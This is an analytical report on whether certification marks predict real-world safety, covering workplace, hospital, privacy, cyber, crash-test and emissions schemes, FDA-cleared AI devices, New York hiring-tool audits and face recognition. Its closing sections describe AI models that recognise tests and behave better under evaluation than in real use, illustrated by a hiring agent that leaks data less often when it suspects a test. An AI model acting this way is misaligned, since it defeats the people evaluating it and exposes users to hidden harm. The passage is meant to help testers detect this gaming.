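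In construction, 45% of firms said they were certified, compared with 29% in public administration and education. Across 51 branches of the economy, those with more accidents had more certificates. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that firms in dangerous trades face more pressure to show that they care about safety.

This is compatible with the American finding that safer workplaces sought certification. Builders may be more likely than schools to get certified, and safer builders more likely than dangerous ones. In the Spanish construction sector, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 186. The same pattern could easily occur with AI. If vendors of medical and hiring systems get certified and vendors of photo filters don't, certified vendors as a group will have more serious incidents, and a comparison that ignores the type of system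 would make the certificate look harmful.

*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2015) followed three certified and three uncertified companies in Iran from 1999 to 2009. In one certified company, injuries fell from an average of 15.9 per 100 employees before certification to 4.9 afterwards, but they had already been falling for two years before certification. Injury rates at the other two certified companies hardly changed, and the study found no detectable effect overall.

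That is weak evidence against the standard. The other two companies averaged only seven to nine injuries a year, so chance could change the count by a third from year to year and hide a 20% improvement. Ghahramani and Summala also warn that the companies may have left some injuries out of their records, perhaps deliberately after certification.

### South Africa's five stars

The South African safety organisation NOSA made real-world results a condition of its rating, which AI certifiers generally don't do. Its auditors scored a company on about 300 points, including whether goods were stacked stably. To get five stars, the company needed at least 91% of the marks and no more than one disabling injury per 200,000 hours of work, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year.

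Hedlund (2014) surveyed manufacturers that NOSA had rated between 1997 and 1999 under its voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety system, and received usable answers from 234. These companies reported 107 permanently disabling injuries, compared with 419 expected at the average rate for South African manufacturing. They also reported 29 deaths, compared with 38 expected, a difference that could be due to chance.

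The gap between a 74% reduction in disabling injuries and a reduction of perhaps 23% in deaths is suspicious, because deaths are much harder to leave out of the records. In the 1980s, Eisner and Leger found that reported injuries fell at top-rated South African mines while the death rate did not change, and they suspected under-reporting. Hedlund allows for other explanations, including errors in the national figures or fatal accidents having different causes.

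Within the scheme, five-star companies had more disabling injuries than four-star companies (4.6 versus 3.8 per 10,000 workers a year). Hedlund still judges the rating "a sound although imperfect predictor" of injuries. But some relationship was almost inevitable, because a company with many injuries could not get five stars.

Counting injuries also gave companies a reason to hide them. NOSA looked at the previous 365 days, so a company that had a fatal accident could let its rating lapse and return a year later with a clean record. Hedlund describes a safety officer who concealed the deaths of two contractors in this way. In the survey, 72% of respondents disagreed that they could hide a sensitive safety issue from an auditor. Those who thought they could tended to come from companies with a worse attitude to safety, but those companies' ratings were not detectably lower.

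An AI certificate that required a low number of incidents would have the same problem. The vendor of the hiring tool could postpone renewing its certificate after a bad year, or not look very hard for discrimination. Someone other than the vendor would have to count the incidents, including those from years when the certificate wasn't in force.

### Accreditation and deaths in American hospitals

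US hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance for older people, can either pay an independent organisation to accredit them or have a state agency inspect them. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 inspected by states, using 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over. The study adjusted for the patients' illnesses and the hospitals' size, type and location.

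| Within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, 6 surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgical conditions | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions was statistically significant by the study's standard. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher, at 3.4 stars out of five compared with 3.2.

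Lam and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality. Because they were testing several outcomes, they set a stricter threshold for statistical significance than usual, and the difference in deaths among medical patients did not meet it. Their best estimate is still that mortality among these patients was 0.4 percentage points lower with accreditation, or one fewer death for every 250 patients, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.8 points.

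Inspectors visited both groups of hospitals, so the study roughly measures what accreditation adds to a state inspection. It can't show how many patients would die if nobody inspected hospitals.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, argues that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve. Studies of patient outcomes are the most relevant here, and *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, found 24 of them. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported no benefit, and no study found harm overall. These totals count weak and strong studies equally, and studies with disappointing results are often harder to publish.

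*Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 1,043 large hospitals accredited by two rival organisations. The Joint Commission inspects every three years, while DNV visits every year and requires hospitals to meet the quality standard ISO 9001. There was no significant difference on 23 of 24 measures, including infections, deaths and readmissions. Deaths from heart failure were lower in the Joint Commission's hospitals, but with 24 comparisons, about one should look significant by chance. Annual visits and the ISO 9001 requirement therefore made no visible difference, although the study could have missed small effects and hospitals chose their accreditors.

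Inspections may have more effect while they are happening. The Joint Commission's inspectors arrive unannounced, so hospitals can't easily arrange to have healthier patients that week. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) found that 7.03% of patients admitted during an inspection week died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. The hospitals had the same accreditation throughout. The most likely explanation is that staff take more care when they are being watched. This is a real effect of inspection, but a buyer who relies on a certificate needs that care to continue after the inspection ends.

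### A privacy seal that attracted bad websites

TRUSTe was the best-known seal for online privacy in the 2000s, and Microsoft and eBay displayed it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that websites with the seal deserved less trust than those without it.

Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs each site offered on separate virtual computers and looked for spyware. Among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

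Economists call this adverse selection, meaning the worst candidates are the most eager to apply. A site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses has more to gain from looking respectable than a famous shop does. If the check is easy to pass, sites like this end up with the seal. In the earlier arithmetic, a useful certificate multiplies the odds that a product is safe by more than 1, but TRUSTe's seal multiplied the odds that a site was trustworthy by about 0.45.

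Even so, nearly 95% of the certified sites were fine. TRUSTe could have truthfully boasted about that record, and nobody would have noticed the problem without comparing certified sites with those that had no seal.

Part of the gap could reflect the kind of site that needs a privacy seal, since a site that never asks for an email address can't send spam. But the difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites. A competing seal, BBBOnLine, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its sites were safer than average. TRUSTe's enforcement was weak by comparison. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and Edelman found that it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without requiring a certified site to change anything in response.

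TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion. It said that 12% of applicants failed, that every successful applicant had to change something first, and that it had expelled Gratis Internet because of complaints. It also said SiteAdvisor tended to be too quick to call sites untrustworthy. But if so, SiteAdvisor was presumably too harsh on sites without the seal as well, so this alone doesn't explain why certified sites did worse. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

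The better defence of TRUSTe is that its certification had a limited scope. TRUSTe checked whether a website followed its own privacy policy, and its website requirements did not cover what a company's downloadable software did to a visitor's computer. A site could therefore follow the rules and still send someone large amounts of email, provided its policy said so. Few visitors would have known this, and the seal didn't indicate it.

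### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The UK's Cyber Essentials certificate covers firewalls, prompt software updates, access control and other basic protections against common attacks. At the ordinary level, an organisation answers a questionnaire and a certifier reviews the answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests.

In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK government's cybersecurity minister reported that organisations certified under the scheme were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. She said the government could "now prove" that the scheme works. An earlier government figure was 80%, which came from comparing organisations with the same insurance policy, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024).

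Using the same policy removes one difference between the groups, but the organisations still chose whether to get certified. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million that could have applied. Those that did are unlikely to be typical. Many probably already had someone in charge of security, and some needed the certificate to win government contracts.

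Still, 92% is a big difference to explain by selection alone. If 25 in every 1,000 uncertified policyholders claim in a year, only 2 in every 1,000 certified ones do. Suppose careful organisations would have made half as many claims anyway. Selection would then account for the fall from 25 to 12.5, and something else must account for the further fall to 2. The controls are a plausible cause because they block some attacks directly. For example, an attacker who relies on an old software fault can't get in once the organisation has installed the update.

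A less flattering possible explanation is that some certified firms forget they are insured, and so make no claim after an attack. CyberSmart notes that many certifiers include insurance with the certificate, often free, so a small firm may have a policy it never set out to buy. The published percentage doesn't measure how many attacks each group suffered. An insurer could settle the matter by comparing claims from the same firms before and after certification, using uncertified firms of similar size as a comparison group.

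### Crash-test ratings and deaths on the road

To produce a crash-test rating, a laboratory drives a car into a barrier at a fixed speed and measures the forces on the dummies inside. Researchers can check the ratings by comparing death rates in cars with many stars and cars with few, but any difference could partly reflect the drivers, since people who buy highly rated cars may also drive more carefully.

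Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010), in *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data*, got around this by studying Swedish collisions between two cars. Both cars are in the same crash, so it matters much less which driver is usually more careful. Suppose a five-star car hits a two-star car in 100 crashes that injure at least one driver. Both drivers are hurt in 20 of them, only the five-star driver in 30, and only the two-star driver in 50. Five-star drivers were hurt 50 times and two-star drivers 70 times, so the five-star car cut the risk by about 29%. (A heavier car also protects its own driver at the other's expense, so researchers have to adjust for weight.)

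The real results for Euro NCAP, Europe's main crash-test programme, were as follows.

| Outcome | Lower risk in five-star cars than in two-star cars | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 10% | ±2.5 points |
| Serious or fatal injury | 23% | ±8 points |
| Fatal injury | 68% | ±32 points |

The rating predicts deaths better than minor injuries, which makes sense because the tests imitate severe crashes. The estimate for deaths is very uncertain because few people died in the crashes studied. Five-star cars were also newer on average, so some of the benefit may come from improvements that the tests did not measure.

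American evidence supports the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, rates cars from "poor" to "good". Two of its researchers, Teoh and Lund (2011), found that when another vehicle struck the driver's side, drivers of cars rated good in the side test were 70% less likely to die than drivers of those rated poor. The institute was checking its own rating, but the data on deaths came from government records.

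Manufacturers can still prepare for the test in ways that don't help much on the road. In 2012 the IIHS introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars and the ratings improved. In 2016 the institute tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had a good rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn a good rating. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and the institute responded by rating the passenger's side as well.

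### Laboratory emissions and Volkswagen

Cars also have to pass laboratory exhaust tests, which predicted emissions in real driving much less well. *From Laboratory to Road*, a study by the International Council on Clean Transportation, compared official carbon dioxide figures for new European cars with drivers' actual fuel use. Real emissions were about 8% above the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and 39% above it for those sold in 2017. For most of that time, the test ran cars through the same 20-minute pattern of speeds on rollers, so manufacturers had years to learn how to do well on it. They could, for example, use special tyres or pump them up harder.

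The gap was wider for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The same group's *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (2014) reported road measurements from 15 diesel cars built to meet the latest limits. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the European limit.

Volkswagen went further than tuning its cars for the test by installing software that detected when a car was on a test stand, using signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software switched the emission controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. Two were Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory, but the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car,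 a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking the law, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Measuring emissions in ordinary use exposed the cheating because the software did not detect a test. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed it, and neither would surprise re-measurements like those in Gujarat if inspectors had used the same test stand. The EU has since added road tests with portable equipment, starting with new types of car in 2017.

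AI models that recognise a test can likewise change their behaviour, even if nobody programmed them to. A tester could reduce this risk for the hiring agent by mixing test applications in with real ones and comparing the results with logs from ordinary use.

### Which marks predicted well

The table puts the main studies side by side.

| Scheme | Evidence required for the mark | Outcome measured | Design | Result |
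|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001, US | Process | Injuries and illnesses | Matching and difference-in-differences | 20% fewer cases |
| OHSAS 18001, Spain | Process | Accidents | One survey, adjusted for sector and size | Slightly fewer minor accidents, more deaths |
| OHSAS 18001, Iran | Process | Injuries | Six companies over 11 years | No overall effect |
| NOSA stars, South Africa | Process and a low injury rate | Deaths and disabling injuries | Comparison with the national average | 74% fewer disabling injuries, unclear for deaths |
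| US hospital accreditation | Mostly process | Deaths and readmissions | Comparison with state-inspected hospitals, adjusted | Small or no difference |
| TRUSTe seal | A privacy policy and compliance with it | Spam, spyware and similar abuses | Certified sites against the rest | More than twice as many bad sites |
| Cyber Essentials, UK | Technical controls, mostly self-reported | Insurance claims | Certified against uncertified policyholders | 92% fewer claims |
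| Euro NCAP stars | Crash tests | Injuries and deaths | Two-car crashes | 68% lower risk of death, five stars against two |
| Laboratory emissions | Exhaust tests | Emissions on the road | Road measurements and fuel records | Large and growing gaps |

Ratings based on tests are not always better than process certificates. The emissions figures came from tests and misled buyers for years, while OHSAS 18001 certified processes and probably prevented injuries. The percentages are not directly comparable, because they compare five-star cars with bad ones but certified factories with ordinary ones.

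For the marks that did well, assessors checked something close to the harm itself. A crash test damages a car in much the way a real crash does, and Cyber Essentials requires the controls that stop common attacks. By contrast, TRUSTe looked at privacy policies when many of the problems were junk mail and spyware.

It was also possible to count the harm. For the car ratings, the count came from police, who had no stake in the result and record a death whatever the car's rating. Where companies keep the count themselves, as in South Africa, a good result is harder to believe. Few people were measuring nitrogen oxides from cars on the road, so a false certificate could last for years.

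Finally, what was certified or rated changed little after it was assessed. A car built later performs in a crash much like the one tested. A factory changes more, but it usually has the same machines and managers a year later.

This pattern comes from the few schemes that researchers were able to study. A mark with no outcome data might predict outcomes very well, and we wouldn't know. The three features are still worth checking in AI marks, because they affect how likely a mark is to work and how quickly anyone would find out if it didn't.

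### Whether AI has the same advantages

Some AI harms are easy to count. An AI hiring agent that sends one applicant's medical records to another has caused one leak, and police and insurers already record self-driving car crashes. Bias is harder to count because it shows up only across many applicants. Bad advice from a chatbot may be harder still, because people who follow it often never report what happened next.

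AI systems do worst on stability. A car model stays in production for years, long enough for researchers to compare its crash record with its rating. If the hiring vendor changes its model every two months, a two-year study will describe a product that no longer exists. Researchers could instead check whether the vendor's test scores have predicted its record across many versions. That would show how useful the test is, even if every version studied has since been replaced.

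Heavily used AI systems can produce enough incidents to compare within a month, whereas crash researchers have to wait years for similar numbers. Suppose two agents each handle a million conversations a month, and one leaks personal data in 1 conversation per 10,000 and the other in 1.5. There would be about 100 leaks from the first and 150 from the second that month, which is enough to tell them apart.

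But somebody has to find and report the leaks, and the logs usually belong to the vendor or its customer. No equivalent of the police report covers every AI system, and a list of incidents, such as the one the EU will collect, is of limited use unless researchers also know how many people used each system. For hiring tools, observational studies could use the same employers' records that an experiment would need, provided the records showed which version of the tool had scored each applicant.

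## Observational studies of assessed AI systems

Two kinds of AI system have gone through compulsory assessment in large enough numbers to study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI by December 2025, and New York City has required outside bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Neither process is certification in the strict sense, because the FDA is a regulator deciding whether a company may sell a device, and New York's auditors calculate figures without deciding whether they are good enough.

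### What clearance requires

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older device does not have to use AI, and the manufacturer is not required to test the new one on patients. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for heart scans, notes that clearance therefore does not certify clinical benefit.

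*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries for 903 devices, 97% of which had taken the 510(k) route. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices and no such study for 218, and were unclear for the other 180. Of the 505 studies, only 12 were randomised trials, 41 followed patients forward in time without randomising them, and 193 used old records. The summaries gave no design for the rest. Fewer than a third of the 505 studies had information about performance by sex, and fewer than a quarter had it by age.

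Even a good clinical study may show only that a program finds tumours in X-rays, not that patients live longer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of effects on patients' health. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials had an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life as their main measure.

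Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials for only three of 1,059 radiology devices, which is probably an undercount. They searched mainly by following links on FDA pages, so they would have missed any trial that the manufacturer had not mentioned there, and European researchers have run large trials of AI for mammograms. Still, the search would need to have missed a great many trials to change the general picture that few of these devices have been tested in one.

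### How many devices manufacturers recalled

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. A recall can mean repairing or relabelling a device as well as removing it from use.

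The last figure describes when recalls happened, not how many there were, so Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a copy of a Reuters investigation, is wrong to present it as twice the recall rate of other devices. The figure also partly reflects how new the devices are, because a device cleared last year cannot yet have had a recall in its third year.

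Lee and colleagues also give estimates that allow for this, in which manufacturers recall 3.4% of AI devices within one year of clearance, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. The recall rate is still highest in the first year and drops to about 1.5% a year over the next two.

The recall counts from Windecker and colleagues differ from those of Lee and colleagues, although both teams used FDA lists of about the same date. Windecker and colleagues found recalls for 43 of 903 devices, with half of the recalls coming within 1.2 years. The difference may come from how each team matched devices to recall records. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures from Lee and colleagues.

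### Whether validated devices fared better

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Since recalls are rare, this means that these devices were nearly three times as likely to be recalled.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reused Windecker and colleagues' data in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and at first found similar results.

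| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Summary does not say | 180 | 7.2% |

Most of the gap disappeared once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features. For a typical scanner-like device with no safety reports against it, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. For devices with missing information, the risk of recall at any given time was 1.39 times as high as for those with a study, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, or no difference. They nevertheless report a higher risk because they counted a link as evidence if it had at least an 80% probability of being real, a lower threshold than medical researchers normally use.

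Hardware could explain much of the gap. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with a machine, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. If 10% of the devices with a clinical study and 50% of those without one included a machine, that difference alone would produce recall rates of 3.1% and 7.1%, close to the real ones. These shares are hypothetical, but Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so it could have skewed their result.

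Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much. Their model also held constant whether a device had any reported safety problems. If a clinical study leads a manufacturer to fix faults before selling a device, the device will have fewer problems and therefore fewer recalls. Comparing only devices that match on reported problems hides that benefit.

On this evidence, validated devices probably did somewhat better, though the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to threefold. Some of the difference will be due to selection, since a manufacturer that pays for a clinical study is probably careful in other ways. Every device in these studies had FDA authorisation, so the comparison concerns the value of extra test evidence among authorised devices and can't show how much harm the FDA prevents by keeping other devices off the market.

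The check may also have changed since. According to Tuoi Tre News, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in an FDA unit that helped examine such devices lost their jobs or left in early 2025. Recall rates for devices cleared before then may not be a good guide to the rates for devices cleared later.

### Why recalls are a poor measure of harm

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons for 113 recalls of 40 devices. One device had a weak battery, another had a probe handle that could crack, and grease inside two scanners caused marks on head scans. Three-quarters of the recalls involved software, but these included recalls of programs that would not start on time or that lost data. A study of how well an AI finds tumours would not have prevented any of these faults. Only a few recalls, such as one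 for a program whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis, seem to involve failures that clinical validation should catch.

Harm can also occur without a recall. If a program misses slightly more tumours in older patients, each miss looks like an ordinary difficult case, and nobody may notice the pattern. Manufacturers can also repair software with updates that they don't label as recalls, which Lee and colleagues' count leaves out. A conscientious manufacturer may recall a device for a fault that a careless one would ignore. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, perhaps partly because more hospitals use their products, so more people can find the faults.

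The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths, but these have worse problems. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five products accounted for over 98% of them. This doesn't show that those products are dangerous, because the database does not record how often they were used, and their manufacturers may have been diligent about reporting. None of the reports included where the event happened. Two involved a death, which both described as not caused by the device. The forms have categories for broken equipment but none well suited to a program that becomes less accurate when a hospital's patients change.

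The most striking case in Tuoi Tre News concerns TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi in the roughly three years it was sold without AI. After the company added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 in about four years, including at least ten injuries. The present owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. Reports per year rose about ninefold, but the reports do not include the number of operations, so they cannot show whether the rate per operation also rose.

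### A mammography tool in routine use

A hospital's own records can provide information that the national databases lack. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, followed 24,427 patients at Johns Hopkins whose screening mammograms were analyzed by Transpara, a program that rates each examination as low, intermediate or elevated risk. They knew which version the hospital was using, how many people had been screened with it and, from biopsies and surgery, who had cancer.

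About a fifth of the patients had previously had breast surgery or had a small metal clip left from a biopsy. Developers have mostly validated such programs on groups without these patients or on groups with unusually many cancers. The table compares the number of cancers the vendor expected per 1,000 examinations with the number radiologists found.

| Risk category | Vendor's expectation | No surgery or clip | Earlier surgery | Biopsy clip |
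|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Intermediate | 4 | 10.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Elevated | 167 | 136 | 48.5 | 49.4 |

The program's categories were in the right order for every group. But a radiologist relying on the vendor's figures would take an elevated rating to mean a one-in-six chance of cancer, when the chance was about one in twenty for patients with earlier surgery. Among patients without cancer, the program gave an elevated rating to 2.7% of those with no surgery or clip and about 6% of those with either.

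The AI does not seem to have missed more cancers in the altered breasts. It rated about 90% of cancers as intermediate or elevated in all three groups, but the two smaller groups had only about 20 cancers each, so their true figures could be as low as 70%.

A single average accuracy figure would not have shown any of this. Ambinder and colleagues also mention their earlier study, which found no significant improvement in cancer detection after the hospital adopted the program. A tool can sort patients well without changing how many cancers doctors find.

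### What a New York bias audit computes

New York's Local Law 144 requires an annual audit and a published summary of the results. The main result is the impact ratio. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 80 of the men and 28 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, so the impact ratio for women is 28 divided by 40, or 0.70. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

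American regulators have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Under that law, the employer in the example could publish its ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Few published audits and little enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that are supposed to tell applicants about the tool.

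The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrules a human conclusion, and employers judge for themselves whether their use meets any of these conditions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Two employers can use the same tool while only the one that gives its score more weight needs an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required.

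The audits that employers did publish looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But several auditors told researchers in a related study that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. An employer with a bad ratio has a reason to withhold it, because publishing it could help someone sue. If employers publish mainly good results, the published ratios will make hiring tools in general look fairer than they are.

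Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025, *Auditing the Audits*) later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%, so this finding contradicts the earlier result less sharply than it seems to.

The state comptroller then examined how well the city was enforcing the law, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the December 2025 report. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Enforcement depended mostly on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

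According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations. The city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to look into all of the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

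### Why a good ratio does not establish fair hiring

An employer may publish a ratio based on little or none of its own data. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer publishing the ratio. If there are too few real records, auditors may use test data. One audit used a random number function to generate applicants' scores, so its results don't measure how the tool treats applicants.

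Many applicants also don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits. Suppose 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women advance, a ratio of 0.90. If another 100 women did not state their sex and only 20 of them advanced, the true ratio is 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the omitted applicants belonged to the group in question and none advanced. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the omitted applicants resembled the rest.

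For tools that give scores, comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, so the women's rate is 0.92 times the men's. If the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and 14 of them are men, the women's interview rate is 0.43 times the men's.

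The ratio also doesn't account for applicants' qualifications. A tool could choose the best men and pick women at random and still have a ratio of 1. A low ratio may reflect differences in experience between the men and women who applied for a job, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of discrimination. The law does not require figures on age or disability, and the audit covers the tool's output but not the hiring decisions that follow. Finding out whether Local Law 144 has made hiring fairer would require employers' hiring records from before and after July 2023, which they don't have to publish.

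### Face recognition in tests and on the street

Biometrics are especially relevant to certification because they are the only systems in the EU's eight high-risk areas that may need assessment by a notified body. They are also easy to test in a laboratory, where the tester knows who is in each photograph. When the US standards institute NIST tested face recognition algorithms in 2018, the best ones failed to find the right person in only about 0.2% of searches through millions of portraits. Most of those portraits showed people facing the camera in good light, so the results may not predict accuracy with street cameras, which often capture people looking down at their phones.

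Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of the London Metropolitan Police's trials of live face recognition in 2018 and 2019. They could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct, though in a few cases the person disappeared into the crowd before anyone could check. The police reported an error rate of about one in 1,000.

Both figures could be right, because the police divided false alerts by the number of faces scanned and the researchers divided them by the number of alerts. If a camera scans 30,000 faces and gives 40 alerts, 30 of them false, it has wrongly flagged 0.1% of passers-by, but 75% of its alerts are wrong. A certificate with an "error rate" is of little use unless readers can tell which of these rates it is.

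Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested a newer system in 2023, partly by having volunteers whose faces were on a watchlist walk past police cameras. At one setting, the system recognised 89% of them and wrongly flagged about one person in 6,000 when the watchlist had 10,000 faces. The police later reported ten false alerts among more than three million faces in routine use in the year to September 2025. That rate is much lower, but the two are not directly comparable because false alerts depend on the size of the watchlist and on how close a match the police require.

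Police records also can't show how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised, since nobody knows they were there. Only a test with volunteers can measure that. Field data are better evidence about false alerts and test data are better evidence about misses, so an assessor should ask for both.

### Language models and agents in use

Developers publish many test results for language models, but outsiders can rarely compare those results with how the same models perform in ordinary use. A 2025 experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford came close to such a comparison. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Three language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People who consulted the same models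 named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a comparison group who used whatever they normally would at home.

People left out symptoms and did not always recognise the right suggestion when a model made it. These problems were a bigger obstacle than the models' medical knowledge. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also only imagining an illness. But the gap was large, and a buyer could have learned very little about the second result from a certificate based on the first kind of test.

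No public study seems to compare AI agents' failure rates in certification tests with their failure rates at customers. Such a study could use AIUC-1's quarterly tests and customers' logs, provided that both covered the same version of the agent and counted the same things as failures. Ideally, it would check separately whether the tests rank agents correctly and whether they predict failure rates accurately. The mammography program got the ranking right but not the rates. An employer choosing between two hiring agents mainly needs the ranking, while a certificate that sets a maximum failure rate depends on an accurate rate.

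### Models that recognise a test

Models that behave differently under test may be reacting to signs of a test, such as an unlikely story, an obviously invented company name or an overly convenient temptation. They may have learned to do this in training, where good behaviour in similar situations earned rewards.

Suppose a certificate allows the hiring agent to leak applicants' data in at most 0.5% of conversations in which someone tries to extract it. The agent leaks in 1% of these conversations when it thinks they are real and in 0.05% when it thinks they are tests. If it recognises 80% of the tester's conversations as tests, the tester will measure a leak rate of 0.24%, so the agent will pass easily. If it mistakes only 5% of real conversations for tests, its leak rate with customers will be about 0.95%, nearly four times the measured rate and almost twice the limit.

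More conversations of the same kind would only give the tester a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The effect also makes the certificate less informative about all agents. If unsafe agents that recognise the test pass about as often as safe ones, the factor by which a certificate raises the odds of safety falls towards 1. (The error can go the other way too. A model that thinks a situation is fictional may do something it would refuse to do to a real person.)

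Testers can reduce the problem by having the agent continue real conversations with personal details removed. They can also check the agent's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, although it may suspect one without writing so. If the certificate also depended on the number of leaks in a random sample of logs from ordinary use, an agent could not easily keep it by behaving well only under test.

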